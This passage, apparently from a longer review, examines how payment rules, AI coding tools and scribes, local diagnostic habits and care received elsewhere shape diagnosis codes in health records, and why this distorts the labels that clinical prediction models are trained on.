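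Their review covers visit patterns as inputs but not whether the outcome is recorded correctly. This omission matters little for an outcome such as death, which Agniel and colleagues used, because deaths become known whether or not the person had been seeing a doctor. It matters more for a diagnosis code, because frequent visits predict both the disease and the chance that someone records it. Visit patterns will therefore help a hospital forecast how many patients will have a diabetes code recorded next year, as long as those patterns stay stable. But if the hospital uses them to find people with undiagnosed diabetes, they may direct it towards patients whom doctors already see often.

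Jeong and colleagues' results suggest that how much data on healthcare use improves a model depends largely on the label used to train it. Adding these data to a basic anaemia model trained on blood results raised the number of cases found per 1,000 tests from 73 to 90. With a model trained on recorded diagnoses, the number rose from 65 to 67.

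## Payment rules and coding software

After a doctor has recognised a disease, someone has to decide whether to code it and which code to use, and that decision can affect how much money a hospital or insurer receives. Coding intensity is the number and severity of the diagnoses that staff code for patients in a given state of health. Coding intensity and the number of recorded cases both rise when staff start to code real illnesses that they used to leave out, which raises recording sensitivity, or when they start to code illnesses that patients don't have, which lowers recording specificity.

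Two American payment schemes and one English one show how the codes that bring in money differ:

| Scheme | Codes that bring in money | Likely effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital payment by diagnosis-related group | Secondary diagnoses that count as complications or comorbidities | More secondary diagnoses, and more severe versions of them |
| Medicare Advantage (US private plans for older people) | Diagnoses on the government's risk-adjustment list | More chronic illness, entered again every year |
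| Quality and Outcomes Framework (English general practice) | Codes for a set of chronic conditions and their care | More frequent codes for these conditions than for others |

### Hospital stays in the US

US insurers pay for most hospital stays by diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category of admissions that should cost about the same to treat. The main diagnosis and any operation determine the basic group. Many groups have severity tiers, which depend on whether the patient has a secondary diagnosis that counts as a complication or comorbidity, or as a major complication or comorbidity. A single qualifying code is usually enough to move the stay into a higher-paying tier.

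Suppose two women at different hospitals lose the same amount of blood during a caesarean and end up with the same low haemoglobin. One doctor writes "acute blood loss anaemia" and the other writes "Hb 9.5, start iron". The first hospital's coder can add a code for anaemia, which may raise the payment. The second hospital's coder can't turn a blood result into a diagnosis, but may ask the doctor whether the patient has anaemia. Software that scans every chart for such results makes it much easier to find the cases to ask about.

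Under this rule, how much a code adds to the payment also depends on the patient's other diagnoses. The anaemia code can raise the payment for a woman with no other complication, but it adds nothing for a woman whose other diagnoses already put her stay in the highest tier. Coders may well record it anyway, but if they put more effort into codes that raise the payment, mild anaemia will go unrecorded more often in very sick women than in otherwise healthy ones.

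Coding intensity was rising before hospitals had today's AI tools. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of admissions from 2012 to 2016, which found that payments and the number of patients in DRGs with major complications rose without a matching increase in the severity of disease. It also cites a federal inspector general who found a similar trend between 2014 and 2019 in Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Sepsis coding rose over much the same years.

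### Medicare Advantage

People on Medicare can choose the traditional scheme, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, or Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer to cover them. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment, reports that 35.5 million people, or 55% of beneficiaries, are enrolled in Medicare Advantage in 2026. It estimates that the government paid these insurers $537 billion in 2025.

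The government pays a Medicare Advantage plan more for members whom it expects to cost more. It gives each member a risk score based on age, sex, recorded diagnoses and a few other facts, with an average of about 1. For example, if a plan received $1,000 a month for a member with a score of 1, a diagnosis that added 0.2 to the score would bring the plan another $2,400 a year. The score uses diagnoses from the previous year, so the plan receives extra money for even a lifelong illness only if somebody records it every year. In traditional Medicare, a doctor's fee for an office visit depends mostly on the service, so recording an extra diagnosis earns the doctor little or nothing.

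MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) estimates that Medicare will spend 14% ($76 billion) more on plan members in 2026 than it would spend on the same people in the traditional scheme. This estimate includes the effects of both coding intensity and favourable selection, in which plans attract people who cost less than their risk scores predict.

Sources disagree on how much of the 14% comes from coding. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites a figure of $40 billion that MedPAC published in 2025. Buck's memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, *MedPAC* (2026), cites an analysis by the scheme's own administrators that puts the difference in coding intensity at 1.5–2%. The alliance campaigns for Medicare Advantage, whose insurers would lose money if Congress cut the payments. Hospitals have their own disputes with these insurers.

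Even a small difference in average risk scores could hide a large difference in how often a particular diagnosis is recorded, because a score adds up many diagnoses and plans have no reason to search for those that don't affect it. A model trained on patients from both schemes could therefore learn that plan members are more likely to have a certain chronic illness, when in fact their insurers just look harder for it. It could also learn that the illness is less dangerous in plan members, because the extra search is likely to turn up milder cases.

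### General practice in England

English general practices receive most of their money as a fixed payment for each registered patient, and entering a diagnosis during a consultation doesn't increase that payment. About 10% of their funding comes from the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), which the National Health Service introduced in 2004. The QOF pays practices for meeting targets in the care of certain chronic conditions, including regular reviews, so practices have a reason to keep their records of those conditions up to date.

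In *Identifying potential biases in code sequences in primary care electronic healthcare records*, Beaney, Clarke and colleagues (2023) followed 3.1 million patients with 7.7 million new diagnoses of 208 long-term conditions. After first recording a diagnosis, practices entered an average of 1.03 further codes a year for conditions in the QOF and 0.32 for the others.

Payment probably doesn't account for all of this difference. The QOF includes diseases such as diabetes, which needs regular check-ups whether or not anyone pays extra for them, whereas a doctor has little reason to keep entering a code for spina bifida. Practices' coding habits matter too. Those that often repeated codes for QOF conditions also tended to repeat codes for other conditions (correlation 0.88). Patients' age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation did not explain the large differences between practices.

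Developers often require two codes before they count a patient as having a disease, to avoid false positives, so repeat codes affect the training label. If further codes arrived at random at the average rates above, 64% of patients with a QOF condition would receive a second code within a year, compared with 27% of patients with another condition. The true shares will differ because real codes cluster and practices enter most of them in the first year after diagnosis. But the two-code rule could still have a much lower sensitivity for conditions outside the QOF.

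Beaney and colleagues were mainly concerned with models that process a patient's codes as a sequence, as language models do with words. Such a model may interpret a repeated code as worsening illness when it only reflects a yearly review. Practices also entered more codes for people in deprived areas. Much of that difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the number of consultations, which suggests that informed presence was a major cause.

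### Postpartum anaemia in hospital claims

Wennberg and colleagues studied coding intensity in US hospitals by analysing claims from April 2022 to March 2025 for Blue Health Intelligence, the data analysis partner of the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers. They included only DRGs with severity tiers and counted an admission as complex if the hospital had coded a complication or comorbidity that put it in a higher tier.

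The share of complex admissions rose from 46.8% to 59.8% at the 10% of hospitals with the largest increase, and from 51.2% to 55.4% at the other hospitals. These figures slightly exaggerate the trend because they start in a spring quarter and end in a winter one, and complex admissions peak in winter. From spring 2022 to spring 2024, the share rose by 8.3 percentage points at the hospitals with the largest increase and by 1.3 points at the others.

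The researchers then turned to maternity admissions and the code for anaemia caused by heavy bleeding. They compared hospitals where the share of admissions with this code had grown by at least 30% with all the others:

| Share of maternity admissions | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coded anaemia, fast-growth hospitals | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Transfusion, fast-growth hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
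| Coded anaemia, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

For every 1,000 women admitted to the fast-growth hospitals, 83 more had an anaemia code at the end of the period than at the start, but only four more had a transfusion. Wennberg and colleagues describe the transfusion rates as relatively flat and conclude that coding had probably changed more than the severity of bleeding. Transfusions did rise by half, so severe anaemia may have become somewhat more common, but not nearly enough to explain a threefold rise in the code.

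Transfusion rates can't show whether the extra diagnoses were false, though. Doctors usually treat mild anaemia after a birth with iron, so a hospital that started to record its mild cases correctly would also code more anaemia without giving more transfusions. The starting figures partly support this explanation. The fast-growth hospitals had initially coded only about half as much anaemia as the others, and selecting hospitals for their growth tends to pick ones with unusually low initial figures. Catching up would have taken them to about 8%, which accounts for roughly half of the rise but not for the further increase to 12.3%.

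#### The audit

At one hospital system where coding had grown exceptionally fast, the share of maternity admissions with the anaemia code rose from 2.9% to 23.5% between 2022 and 2024. An insurer's reviewers, who included an obstetrician, audited charts there and found that fewer than 20% of the cases they checked met established clinical criteria.

Of every 1,000 women admitted in 2024, 235 had the code. If those cases were typical, at least 188 of the 235 did not meet the criteria, so recording specificity by these criteria can't have been much above 80% that year. In 2022, only 29 of every 1,000 had the code, so at most 29 could have had it wrongly.

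This is better evidence of false diagnoses than the transfusion rates, but it comes from a single outlier and an insurer that had to pay the claims. Wennberg and colleagues don't report the number of charts or the criteria, and fewer cases would meet a stricter definition of anaemia. The codes may also have been valid for billing, because US coders can rely on the doctor's statement alone.

### The dispute over AI

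Hospitals increasingly use two kinds of AI that can affect coding. Ambient scribes listen to the conversation between doctor and patient and draft the note. Coding software searches notes, laboratory results and problem lists for diagnoses the hospital could bill for. Wennberg and colleagues suggest that these tools contributed to the rise in complex admissions. They estimate that coding intensity caused about a fifth of the 9% increase in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024.

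Their claims data show when coding changed but not which hospitals used AI, so the researchers rely on surveys and company announcements to connect the two. In one survey of 43 non-profit hospital respondents in autumn 2024, 60% were testing or using ambient scribes, and 45% were testing or using software that codes without a human. The timing doesn't fit perfectly either. The researchers place the wider use of AI in 2024 and 2025, but the hospitals with the largest increase had already seen 7.4 of their eventual 13 percentage points of growth in complex admissions by the last quarter of 2023.

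In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents the insurers, published a follow-up. Hospitals billed 40% of inpatient cases as medically complex at the end of 2025, up from 37% at the start of 2023, according to Wilkins (2026), in *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices*. These percentages are lower than those in the March analysis, so the two analyses evidently counted admissions differently. Niasse (2026), in the Reuters report *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, puts the extra cost at $942 million over 2024 and 2025 compared with 2023, including $653 million from secondary diagnoses.

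The follow-up also found that, among patients having major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial bowel blockage rose by 55% and diagnoses of excess acid in the body by 33% between early 2023 and late 2025. Without the starting rates, it is hard to tell how many patients this involves, since a 55% increase could be from 2% to 3.1% or from 20% to 31%. Anaemia diagnoses also rose, again without more transfusions. The association noted that some of these secondary diagnoses can be based on a single laboratory value, which makes them easy for software to find (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026)).

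The association's own staff do not blame AI alone. Luke Chalker, a co-author of the follow-up, told CNBC that "multiple factors contribute to coding intensity". Muoio (2026) reports in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* that Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, acknowledged that some of the new coding may be correct but thought "technology-enabled upcoding" more likely. Upcoding means billing for more severe illness than the patient has.

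#### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association attributes higher coding intensity partly to sicker patients. The population is ageing, chronic disease is becoming more common, and patients with simpler problems are increasingly treated without being admitted. As evidence, the association cites the case-mix index, which it treats as a measure of how ill a hospital's patients are and which rose by roughly 5% from 2019 to 2024. But the index is an average based on patients' payment groups, so more intensive coding raises it even if patients are no sicker.

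Sicker patients could still explain part of the overall rise in complex admissions, but they don't explain the maternity figures well. Recorded anaemia after childbirth tripled in three years at some hospitals and barely changed at others, and an ageing population could not produce that difference.

The association also points to changes in coding guidelines and code systems. The guideline changes it mentions concern how complex an office visit was, not which diseases the patient had. US hospitals replaced their old diagnosis codes in 2015, well before these claims begin. National rules can't easily explain such large differences between hospitals, although local coding habits might.

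Its third argument is that AI makes coding more accurate. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that the companies selling the software go further and say it corrects years of under-documentation. Many diagnoses do go unrecorded, as with anaemia in UK Biobank.

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* favours a similar explanation. It covers six US health systems that had announced the use of AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the higher levels of complexity rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 12 to 20 points for new ones. However, the analysis has no comparison group of systems without scribes, the rules for choosing a visit level changed in 2021, and scribes weren't in wide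 use for most of the period. The figures also offer little evidence about whether the new diagnoses are right, because they measure visit levels rather than diagnoses.

Everyone in this dispute has money at stake. The Blue Cross insurers pay the hospital bills, and hospitals earn more when they code more complications. Software companies advertise this extra income, and one claims its scribe brings in $13,000 more per clinician each year. Trilliant Health sells data and analysis to the healthcare industry. Insurers do not always oppose intensive coding, because it raises their own income from Medicare Advantage. Trilliant Health notes that Kaiser Permanente, an insurer and hospital group, agreed to pay $556 million to settle government allegations of fraudulent coding.

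Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, thinks both explanations are partly right. He told CNBC, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, that many of the new diagnoses are legitimate ones that hospitals used to miss, while others raise the payment but don't change the patient's care.

#### Better labels or worse ones

Insurers may object to paying for a mild complication even if the diagnosis is correct, but someone training a prediction model cares about whether it is correct. Suppose 150 of every 1,000 women have anaemia after giving birth, and a hospital used to code anaemia for 40 of them and for no women without it. It now codes anaemia for 123 of every 1,000 women.

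| | Before | After, if all the extra codes are right | After, if all the extra codes are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with the code | 40 | 123 | 123 |
| Recording sensitivity | 27% | 82% | 27% |
| Recording specificity | 100% | 100% | 90% |

If the extra codes are right, the labels have improved a lot, and a model trained on them should find more of the women who are ill. If they are wrong, two-thirds of the women labeled positive are healthy. A developer can't tell which is true from claims alone and would need the blood results or a chart review.

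### AI scribes and the wording of notes

A scribe can change the record before anyone assigns a code. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual check-ups at two Boston hospital systems. The visits had an AI scribe, a human scribe, or no scribe, and those without one took place either during the same period or before AI scribes were introduced. The researchers matched the visits on patients' social and clinical characteristics and used the language model GPT-4o to estimate how many psychiatric symptoms each note described.

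Notes by AI scribes had higher symptom levels in all six areas examined, such as mood and thinking. Yet doctors were less likely to respond with a referral, a new psychiatric diagnosis or an antidepressant than in visits without a scribe during the same period (adjusted odds ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.95). If 20% of visits without a scribe led to one of these steps, about 17% of visits with an AI scribe would. Human scribes made no clear difference.

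An AI scribe may record minor complaints that a doctor would have left out, so patients with more recorded symptoms may be no more ill. Doctors may also think less about a symptom when they don't have to write it down. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. Because doctors were not randomly assigned to use a scribe, those who used one may have differed from the others in ways that matching didn't account for. The study also combined diagnoses with referrals and prescriptions, so the odds ratio doesn't show how much diagnoses alone changed.

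#### When one word decides the code

Doctors can edit the scribe's draft before signing it, and small edits can affect the label. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, a preprint from the University of California, Irvine, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared drafts with final notes in 62,811 note sections from outpatient visits. They looked for words that express uncertainty, such as "likely" or "possible". In one of their illustrations, the doctor changes "This patient has pneumonia" to "This patient likely has pneumonia". US coders may not code an uncertain diagnosis after an office visit, so with "likely" added, the patient would not get a pneumonia code.

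In the passages they reworded, doctors added hedging to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all of it from 3,135. They removed 6,990 hedging terms and added 10,381. Most of this increase may reflect longer text, since the study's average word counts imply about 2.9 hedging terms per 100 words before editing and 3.0 after. The list of terms was also broad, including "or" and "if". But when doctors swapped one hedging term for another, the most common change was from "likely" to "possibly", which makes a diagnosis sound less certain.

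In about 90% of the sections, doctors made no wording changes related to hedging. Some of those drafts were no doubt fine, but in others a busy doctor may not have noticed that the software had stated a diagnosis too firmly. Zhou and colleagues did not compare the final notes with notes written without AI, or check which codes followed, so it is unclear whether scribes lead to more false diagnosis codes. Doctors also edited the drafts from the study's two commercial scribes slightly differently, so a hospital might alter its notes just by changing supplier.

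### Effects on prediction models

None of these analyses of coding software and scribes tested a clinical prediction model, so they don't directly measure how much the changes affect predictions. Beaney and colleagues warn that differences in how often practices repeat codes could bias models, but they didn't measure this bias. A direct test could compare a model's errors before and after a hospital introduced the software, using chart reviews or laboratory results to determine who was really ill.

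The psychiatric study suggests that a model trained to predict psychiatric diagnoses from notes written without a scribe could predict too many once a scribe is used. The model learns how often doctors diagnose patients whose notes describe a given level of symptoms, and that rate will fall if the scribe adds symptoms to the notes but doctors don't make more diagnoses.

If every woman in the maternity data who had a transfusion at the fast-growth hospitals also had the anaemia code, then 20% of the women with the code had a transfusion in spring 2022, but only about 10% did in early 2025. A model that used the code as an input and was trained on the spring 2022 data would predict roughly twice as many transfusions among these women in early 2025 as actually took place.

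## Local diagnostic and coding norms

Hospitals can record the same illness at very different rates even when the same payment rules apply. Their doctors differ in how readily they order a test, how abnormal a result has to be before they call it a disease, and whether they then write the disease down in a way that produces a code. If only a test can reveal the disease, recording sensitivity is the product of three shares:

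sensitivity = share of ill patients tested × share of these whom doctors judge to be ill × share of these who get a code.

Suppose hospital A tests 90% of ill patients, its doctors recognise the disease in 80% of those they test, and they code half of the cases they recognise. Hospital B tests only 45% of ill patients, and its doctors also recognise the disease in 80% of those they test, but they code every case they recognise. At both hospitals, the codes have a sensitivity of 36% and miss 64 of every 100 ill patients. A developer could look up an abnormal result for 54 of those 64 at hospital A, but for only 9 at hospital B, which never tested the other 55.

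### Two children's hospitals

*Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* (Guo, Morse and colleagues, 2024) compared 59,298 admissions to the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto with 24,639 admissions of children to Stanford Medicine in California, all between June 2018 and August 2022. The median age was six at both hospitals. The researchers left out newborns because only Stanford has a maternity unit.

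The researchers chose seven conditions that a blood test can define. An admission got a positive laboratory label if at least one result crossed a threshold, and a positive diagnosis label if staff had assigned at least one relevant code. They used fixed thresholds for mild, moderate and severe results, as well as each hospital's own normal range. The table uses the moderate threshold. An odds ratio above 1 means the label was more common at Stanford.

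| Condition | Blood result, SickKids | Blood result, Stanford | Odds ratio | Code, SickKids | Code, Stanford | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | 2.8% | 6.3% | 2.1 | 0.3% | 4.6% | 15.1 |
| High potassium | 3.3% | 4.6% | 1.4 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 18.4 |
| Low blood sugar | 3.5% | 4.8% | 1.4 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 4.3 |
| Low sodium | 1.5% | 3.7% | 2.5 | 0.7% | 2.9% | 4.2 |
| Low neutrophils (white blood cells) | 5.6% | 4.8% | 0.9 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 2.2 |
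| Anaemia | 28.7% | 38.3% | 1.6 | 1.6% | 17.2% | 9.7 |
| Low platelets | 7.0% | 9.5% | 1.4 | 0.3% | 8.7% | 14.8 |

The odds ratios are adjusted for age group and repeat admissions, so they don't exactly match the percentages. They ranged from 2.2 to 18.4 for codes and from 0.7 to 2.9 for blood results across all the thresholds. The mismatch is clearest for neutrophils. Severely low counts were more common at SickKids (3.9% of admissions versus 2.6% at Stanford), yet Stanford coded neutropenia more than twice as often.

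Blood results are also an imperfect measure of illness. SickKids did significantly fewer of each test per day in hospital, and untested children counted as not having the condition. More frequent testing is also more likely to catch a brief abnormality, so the laboratory labels may exaggerate how much sicker the Stanford children were. They probably were a little sicker, since 0.8% of admissions at Stanford ended in death, compared with 0.5% at SickKids.

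The codes had an average sensitivity of 0.20 and an average specificity of 0.98 when measured against the laboratory labels. These averages cover all seven conditions, every threshold and all three groups, the third being 159,985 adult admissions at Stanford. Sensitivity was lower and specificity higher at SickKids than among the Stanford children.

Some of the missing codes are reasonable, since a doctor need not diagnose anything when a child's sodium dips slightly and recovers. But this can't explain most of the omissions for platelets at SickKids, where 2,328 admissions had a severely low count and only 192 had a code for low platelets of any severity. More than nine in ten of the severe cases therefore had no code. When the relationship between the recorded label and the true condition differs between places or times, this is called label drift, and it is far larger between these two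 hospitals than most developers would expect.

Guo and colleagues can't say what caused the difference. One hospital is Canadian and the other American, so national coding practices and payment may play a part. The codes also came from two databases with different structures. Three clinicians checked the Stanford data for errors, but access rules allowed only one to check the SickKids data, so some diagnoses may have been lost between the hospital's software and the research database. The study also covers only conditions that a blood result can define, and the results may differ for diseases that doctors diagnose from symptoms or scans.

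#### The same blood count, normal in one hospital and low in the other

Each laboratory reports a reference range, the span of results it treats as normal, and the two hospitals' ranges for platelets and potassium differed noticeably. Some of the SickKids ranges came from a Canadian project that set new ones for children. The choice of range can reverse the comparison between the hospitals:

| Share of admissions | SickKids | Stanford |
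|---|---|---|
| Low platelets, hospital's own range | 18.0% | 15.6% |
| Low platelets, fixed mild threshold | 11.9% | 15.6% |
| High potassium, hospital's own range | 9.2% | 6.5% |
| High potassium, fixed mild threshold | 5.7% | 7.5% |

Developers often convert blood results into "low", "normal" and "high" before they train a model. Two children with the same platelet count could then have different inputs if their hospitals use different cutoffs. This is an example of signal drift, a difference between places or times in how a model's inputs are measured, coded or timed. Developers can avoid it by using the number itself. But a result flagged as abnormal may also prompt a doctor to repeat the test or start treatment, and those actions enter the record too.

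SickKids flagged more children as having low platelets than Stanford did but gave far fewer of them a diagnosis code for it, so the hospitals' reference ranges don't explain the missing codes.

### Differences within a hospital

Units in the same hospital can have different coding habits. Guo and colleagues ranked each hospital's units by how often children had abnormal results and by how often they had the matching code. At Stanford the two rankings were fairly similar, with correlations from 0.51 for low sodium to 0.87 for low neutrophils. At SickKids the correlations ranged from 0.01 for low blood sugar to 0.36 for anaemia, so units with more abnormal results did not necessarily have more codes. A model trained on these codes that uses the unit as an input could underestimate the risk of low blood sugar on units where staff rarely code it. The SickKids correlations may be too low, though,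 because only 209 admissions had a low blood sugar code, and rates based on so few cases vary a lot by chance.

The diabetes codes a developer finds also depend on which part of the record they use. *Catch Me if You Can* (2021) examined codes for uncontrolled diabetes, which should become more common after an HbA1c result above 9% (75 mmol/mol). The odds of such a code rose by only 2% to 22% after the result, depending on whether the code was sought in, for example, the problem list or the diagnoses for a single visit. The number of codes also depended on the number of providers and departments. Departments may well have different habits, but informed presence could produce the same pattern.

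*Validity of registration of ICD codes and prescriptions in a research database* found that in Swedish primary care, both the health centre and the individual doctor affected how often a diagnosis was coded, and the doctor had the larger effect. Coding also varied by condition, with diabetes coded most often and heart failure least often.

Some health systems seem to code diabetes almost completely. In a dataset built from patients with type 2 diabetes at UF Health in Florida, *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data* found a type 2 diabetes code for 98.6% of those with an HbA1c of at least 6.5%, the usual threshold for the disease. Much of this agreement came from selecting patients who had the disease.

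#### Doctors who work at several hospitals

Doctors often work at more than one hospital, so researchers can check whether the same doctor's patients get different codes at different hospitals. Sacarny (2018), in *Adoption and Learning Across Hospitals*, did this for patients with heart failure on traditional Medicare. A hospital can use a vague code, "congestive heart failure, unspecified", or a detailed one for the part of the heartbeat affected. In its 2008 fiscal year, Medicare began paying more for the detailed codes, under the same rule for every hospital in the study.

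In 2010 the average hospital used a detailed code for 55% of its heart failure patients. Hospitals varied widely, even after Sacarny adjusted for differences between their patients. A hospital two standard deviations below the average used a detailed code for 24% of patients, compared with 85% at a hospital two standard deviations above it.

These differences did not come only from the doctors. When Sacarny also accounted for who was treating the patient, the standard deviation between hospitals barely changed, going from 15 percentage points to 16. Individual doctors also differed from one another by about as much as hospitals did. The hospital may matter more here than the health centre did in Sweden because US hospitals have coding staff, who can ask a doctor for the missing detail.

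Sacarny found that hospitals with better survival after heart attacks also tended to use the detailed heart failure codes more. A prediction model might therefore learn that unspecified heart failure is especially dangerous, when the vague code is partly a sign of a hospital with worse results. Adding the patient's region to the model would not be enough to correct this, because region explained at most a quarter of the variation in hospitals' coding styles.

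### Patients who moved

A region may have many recorded diagnoses because its people are sicker or because its doctors diagnose and code more. Comparing residents of different regions can't separate the two explanations, but following people who move between regions can, because moving changes their doctors but not the illnesses they already have.

Suppose people in one region average two recorded chronic conditions and people in another average three. If the whole gap is due to illness, people who move from the first region to the second should still average about two. If it is all due to local diagnostic and coding habits, their average should soon rise to three. A rise to 2.5 would mean that habits account for half the gap.

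In *Regional Variations in Diagnostic Practices*, Song, Skinner and colleagues (2010) applied this idea to Medicare claims from 1999 to 2006. They divided 306 US hospital regions into fifths by how much Medicare spent on people in their last six months of life, which reflects how intensively local doctors practise more than how ill the population is. They studied 51,914 people over 65 who had moved once, stayed in traditional Medicare and survived at least three years after moving. They counted diagnoses of nine serious chronic conditions. To exclude diagnoses that a doctor was only considering, they required either a hospital code or two doctors' codes recorded at least a week apart.

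People who left the least intensive regions looked much the same beforehand wherever they were going. Those bound for a similar region had an average of 0.59 recorded conditions and 7.5 laboratory tests a year, and those bound for a more intensive one had 0.55 conditions and 7.5 tests. Their records then diverged:

| Increase after leaving a region in the lowest fifth | Moved to a region in the same fifth | Moved to a more intensive region |
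|---|---|---|
| Recorded chronic conditions | 62% | 101% |
| Imaging | 24% | 66% |
| Laboratory tests | 24% | 74% |

Much of the increase in diagnoses came from patients getting older and doctors everywhere diagnosing more, rather than from moving. Even people who stayed in the lowest fifth had 66% more diagnoses. Only the extra increase in the last column suggests an effect of local habits.

By the end, people who had moved to the most intensive fifth of regions had Medicare risk scores 19% higher on average than those who had moved to the least intensive fifth. Yet people who moved to a more intensive region and those who moved to a less intensive one had the same relative risk of dying within a year (0.94). Song and colleagues calculated that adjusting for the 19% difference in scores would make the death rate in the most intensive regions look 15% lower than it was. A model that uses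 recorded diagnoses to predict death could similarly overestimate the risk of patients in those regions.

#### How much of the regional difference is local habit

In *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care*, Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams (2016) developed the method further using Medicare data from 1998 to 2008. They treated a patient's recorded health as the sum of true health and an error that depends on the place and year. When people moved, the number of chronic conditions in their records immediately changed by about half the difference between the two regions. Local practice therefore accounted for about half the regional variation in recorded health, and true health for the rest.

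The method allows for movers being sicker than other people, and for health changing around the time of a move. It fails if people whose health is about to get worse tend to choose regions where doctors diagnose more, for example because they want to be near a large hospital. The number of recorded conditions showed no meaningful trend before the move, and Song and colleagues found similar death rates. Both findings count against this possibility, but neither can rule it out completely.

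*Adjusting Risk Adjustment* (Finkelstein, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2017) used the same approach to estimate how far each region's risk scores were off. The correction lowered the average score in Miami by 13%, the largest cut, and raised it in St. Paul, Minnesota, by 10%, the largest increase. Patients in McAllen, a Texas city already known for its high medical spending, looked 25% sicker than those in El Paso before the correction and 15% sicker after it.

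McAllen's patients were thus still sicker. More generally, doctors tended to diagnose more in regions where people were less healthy, so the records exaggerated a real difference. A developer would also be wrong to assume that all the extra diagnoses in such a region were spurious.

Payment rules can't easily explain these results, because everyone was in traditional Medicare, which has the same rules nationwide. The data are old, though, and come from people over 65. Electronic records and coding software have spread since 2008, so local habits may account for a larger or smaller share today.

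### Which habits differ

Testing is the easiest habit to study because claims and records show each test. Finkelstein and colleagues (2016) estimated that differences between patients explained only 9% of the gap in diagnostic tests between regions with above-average and below-average use, but 71% of the gap in emergency room visits, which patients can decide on themselves. For medical care as a whole, Badinski, Finkelstein and colleagues (2024), in *Geographic Variation in Healthcare Utilization*, attributed at least a third of the regional variation to how intensively doctors treat similar patients.

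More tests will uncover some real disease, so part of the local difference in diagnoses must come from testing. Informed presence also contributes. Wennberg (2013) found that illness measures based on Medicare diagnoses explained regional differences in mortality better once they were corrected for how often people in each region saw doctors.

There is some evidence that doctors' habits in recording diagnoses also matter a lot. *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care* reports in its appendix that recorded illness rose when patients moved to regions that diagnose more, and fell by a similar amount when they moved in the opposite direction. If regions differed mainly in how often doctors find conditions, the fall should be smaller than the rise, because patients who already know they have a condition such as high blood pressure can tell their next doctor. The paper cautiously suggests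 that regions differ mainly in whether doctors put a known condition on a claim.

The figures from Song and colleagues fit this explanation less well. Among people who started in the middle fifth of regions by intensity, recorded conditions increased by 85% after a move to a more intensive region, 60% after a move within the same fifth and 65% after a move to a less intensive region. If patients kept the diagnoses they had gained, the increase should have been smaller after a move to a less intensive region than after a move within the same fifth, but it was not. However, the groups were small, and the 65% for moves to less intensive regions could plausibly be anything from 54% to 77%.

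Sacarny's study comes closest to isolating documentation habits, because every patient in it already had a heart failure code. Testing may still play some part, since doctors usually need a heart scan to know which type of heart failure a patient has.

The threshold for calling a result a disease is the hardest to measure. When a SickKids patient had a very low platelet count and no code, the doctor may have seen no need for a separate diagnosis, or may have made the diagnosis and recorded it only in a note. Guo and colleagues counted both as a missing code. *Construction of a Multisite DataLink Using Electronic Health Records* has the same problem. It applied one definition of diabetes to eleven US health systems and still found differences in how new cases were first identified. The researchers listed reference ranges, doctors' coding and tests done elsewhere among the possible reasons,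 but had not yet worked out how much each contributed. Separating doctors' diagnostic judgment from their coding habits would require reading the notes of patients with the same abnormal result and checking for uncoded diagnoses.

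## Diagnoses made elsewhere

A hospital's records will lack the diagnoses that other hospitals made, even if it tests every patient who needs testing and codes every disease it finds. This problem is separate from that of patients who rarely see a doctor, since a person may have ten appointments a year at other clinics.

Suppose a man has had type 2 diabetes for 12 years when he moves house and registers with a new clinic in March. His new doctor records the diabetes at the first appointment. In October he has a stroke, and an ambulance takes him to a hospital that doesn't share records with the clinic. In the clinic's data, he has no medical history before March, appears to develop diabetes that month and stays well in October. A developer who used these data to predict strokes would count him as a patient with newly diagnosed diabetes who didn't have a stroke.

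### Outcomes treated at another hospital

Many prediction models estimate the risk that a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. *Care fragmentation and readmission mortality and length of stay*, which used US national data from 2018 to 2020, found that about a quarter of readmitted adults go to a different hospital. *Association of Fragmented Readmissions and Electronic Information Sharing With Discharge Destination* found that the share among older adults was 31.6%. These patients may be recorded as not readmitted at the first hospital. In 2018–2019, patients readmitted elsewhere had 18–20% higher odds of dying in hospital than those who returned to the same one, so the missing readmissions tend to be more serious.

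Hospitals differ in how much of their patients' care takes place elsewhere, which can make equally good hospitals look different. *Private-Sector Readmissions for Inpatient Surgery in Veterans Health Administration Hospitals* split 104 US veterans' hospitals into two halves by the share of surgical readmissions that took place outside the veterans' system. The true readmission rates were close, at 13.9% in the half with the lower outside share and 13.5% in the other. When only returns to a veterans' hospital were counted, the rates were 11.6% and 9.7%. Some gap was bound to appear because the study sorted the hospitals by this share. But a developer with only the veterans' records would have seen the same gap and might have attributed it to better care.

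### Old disease that looks new

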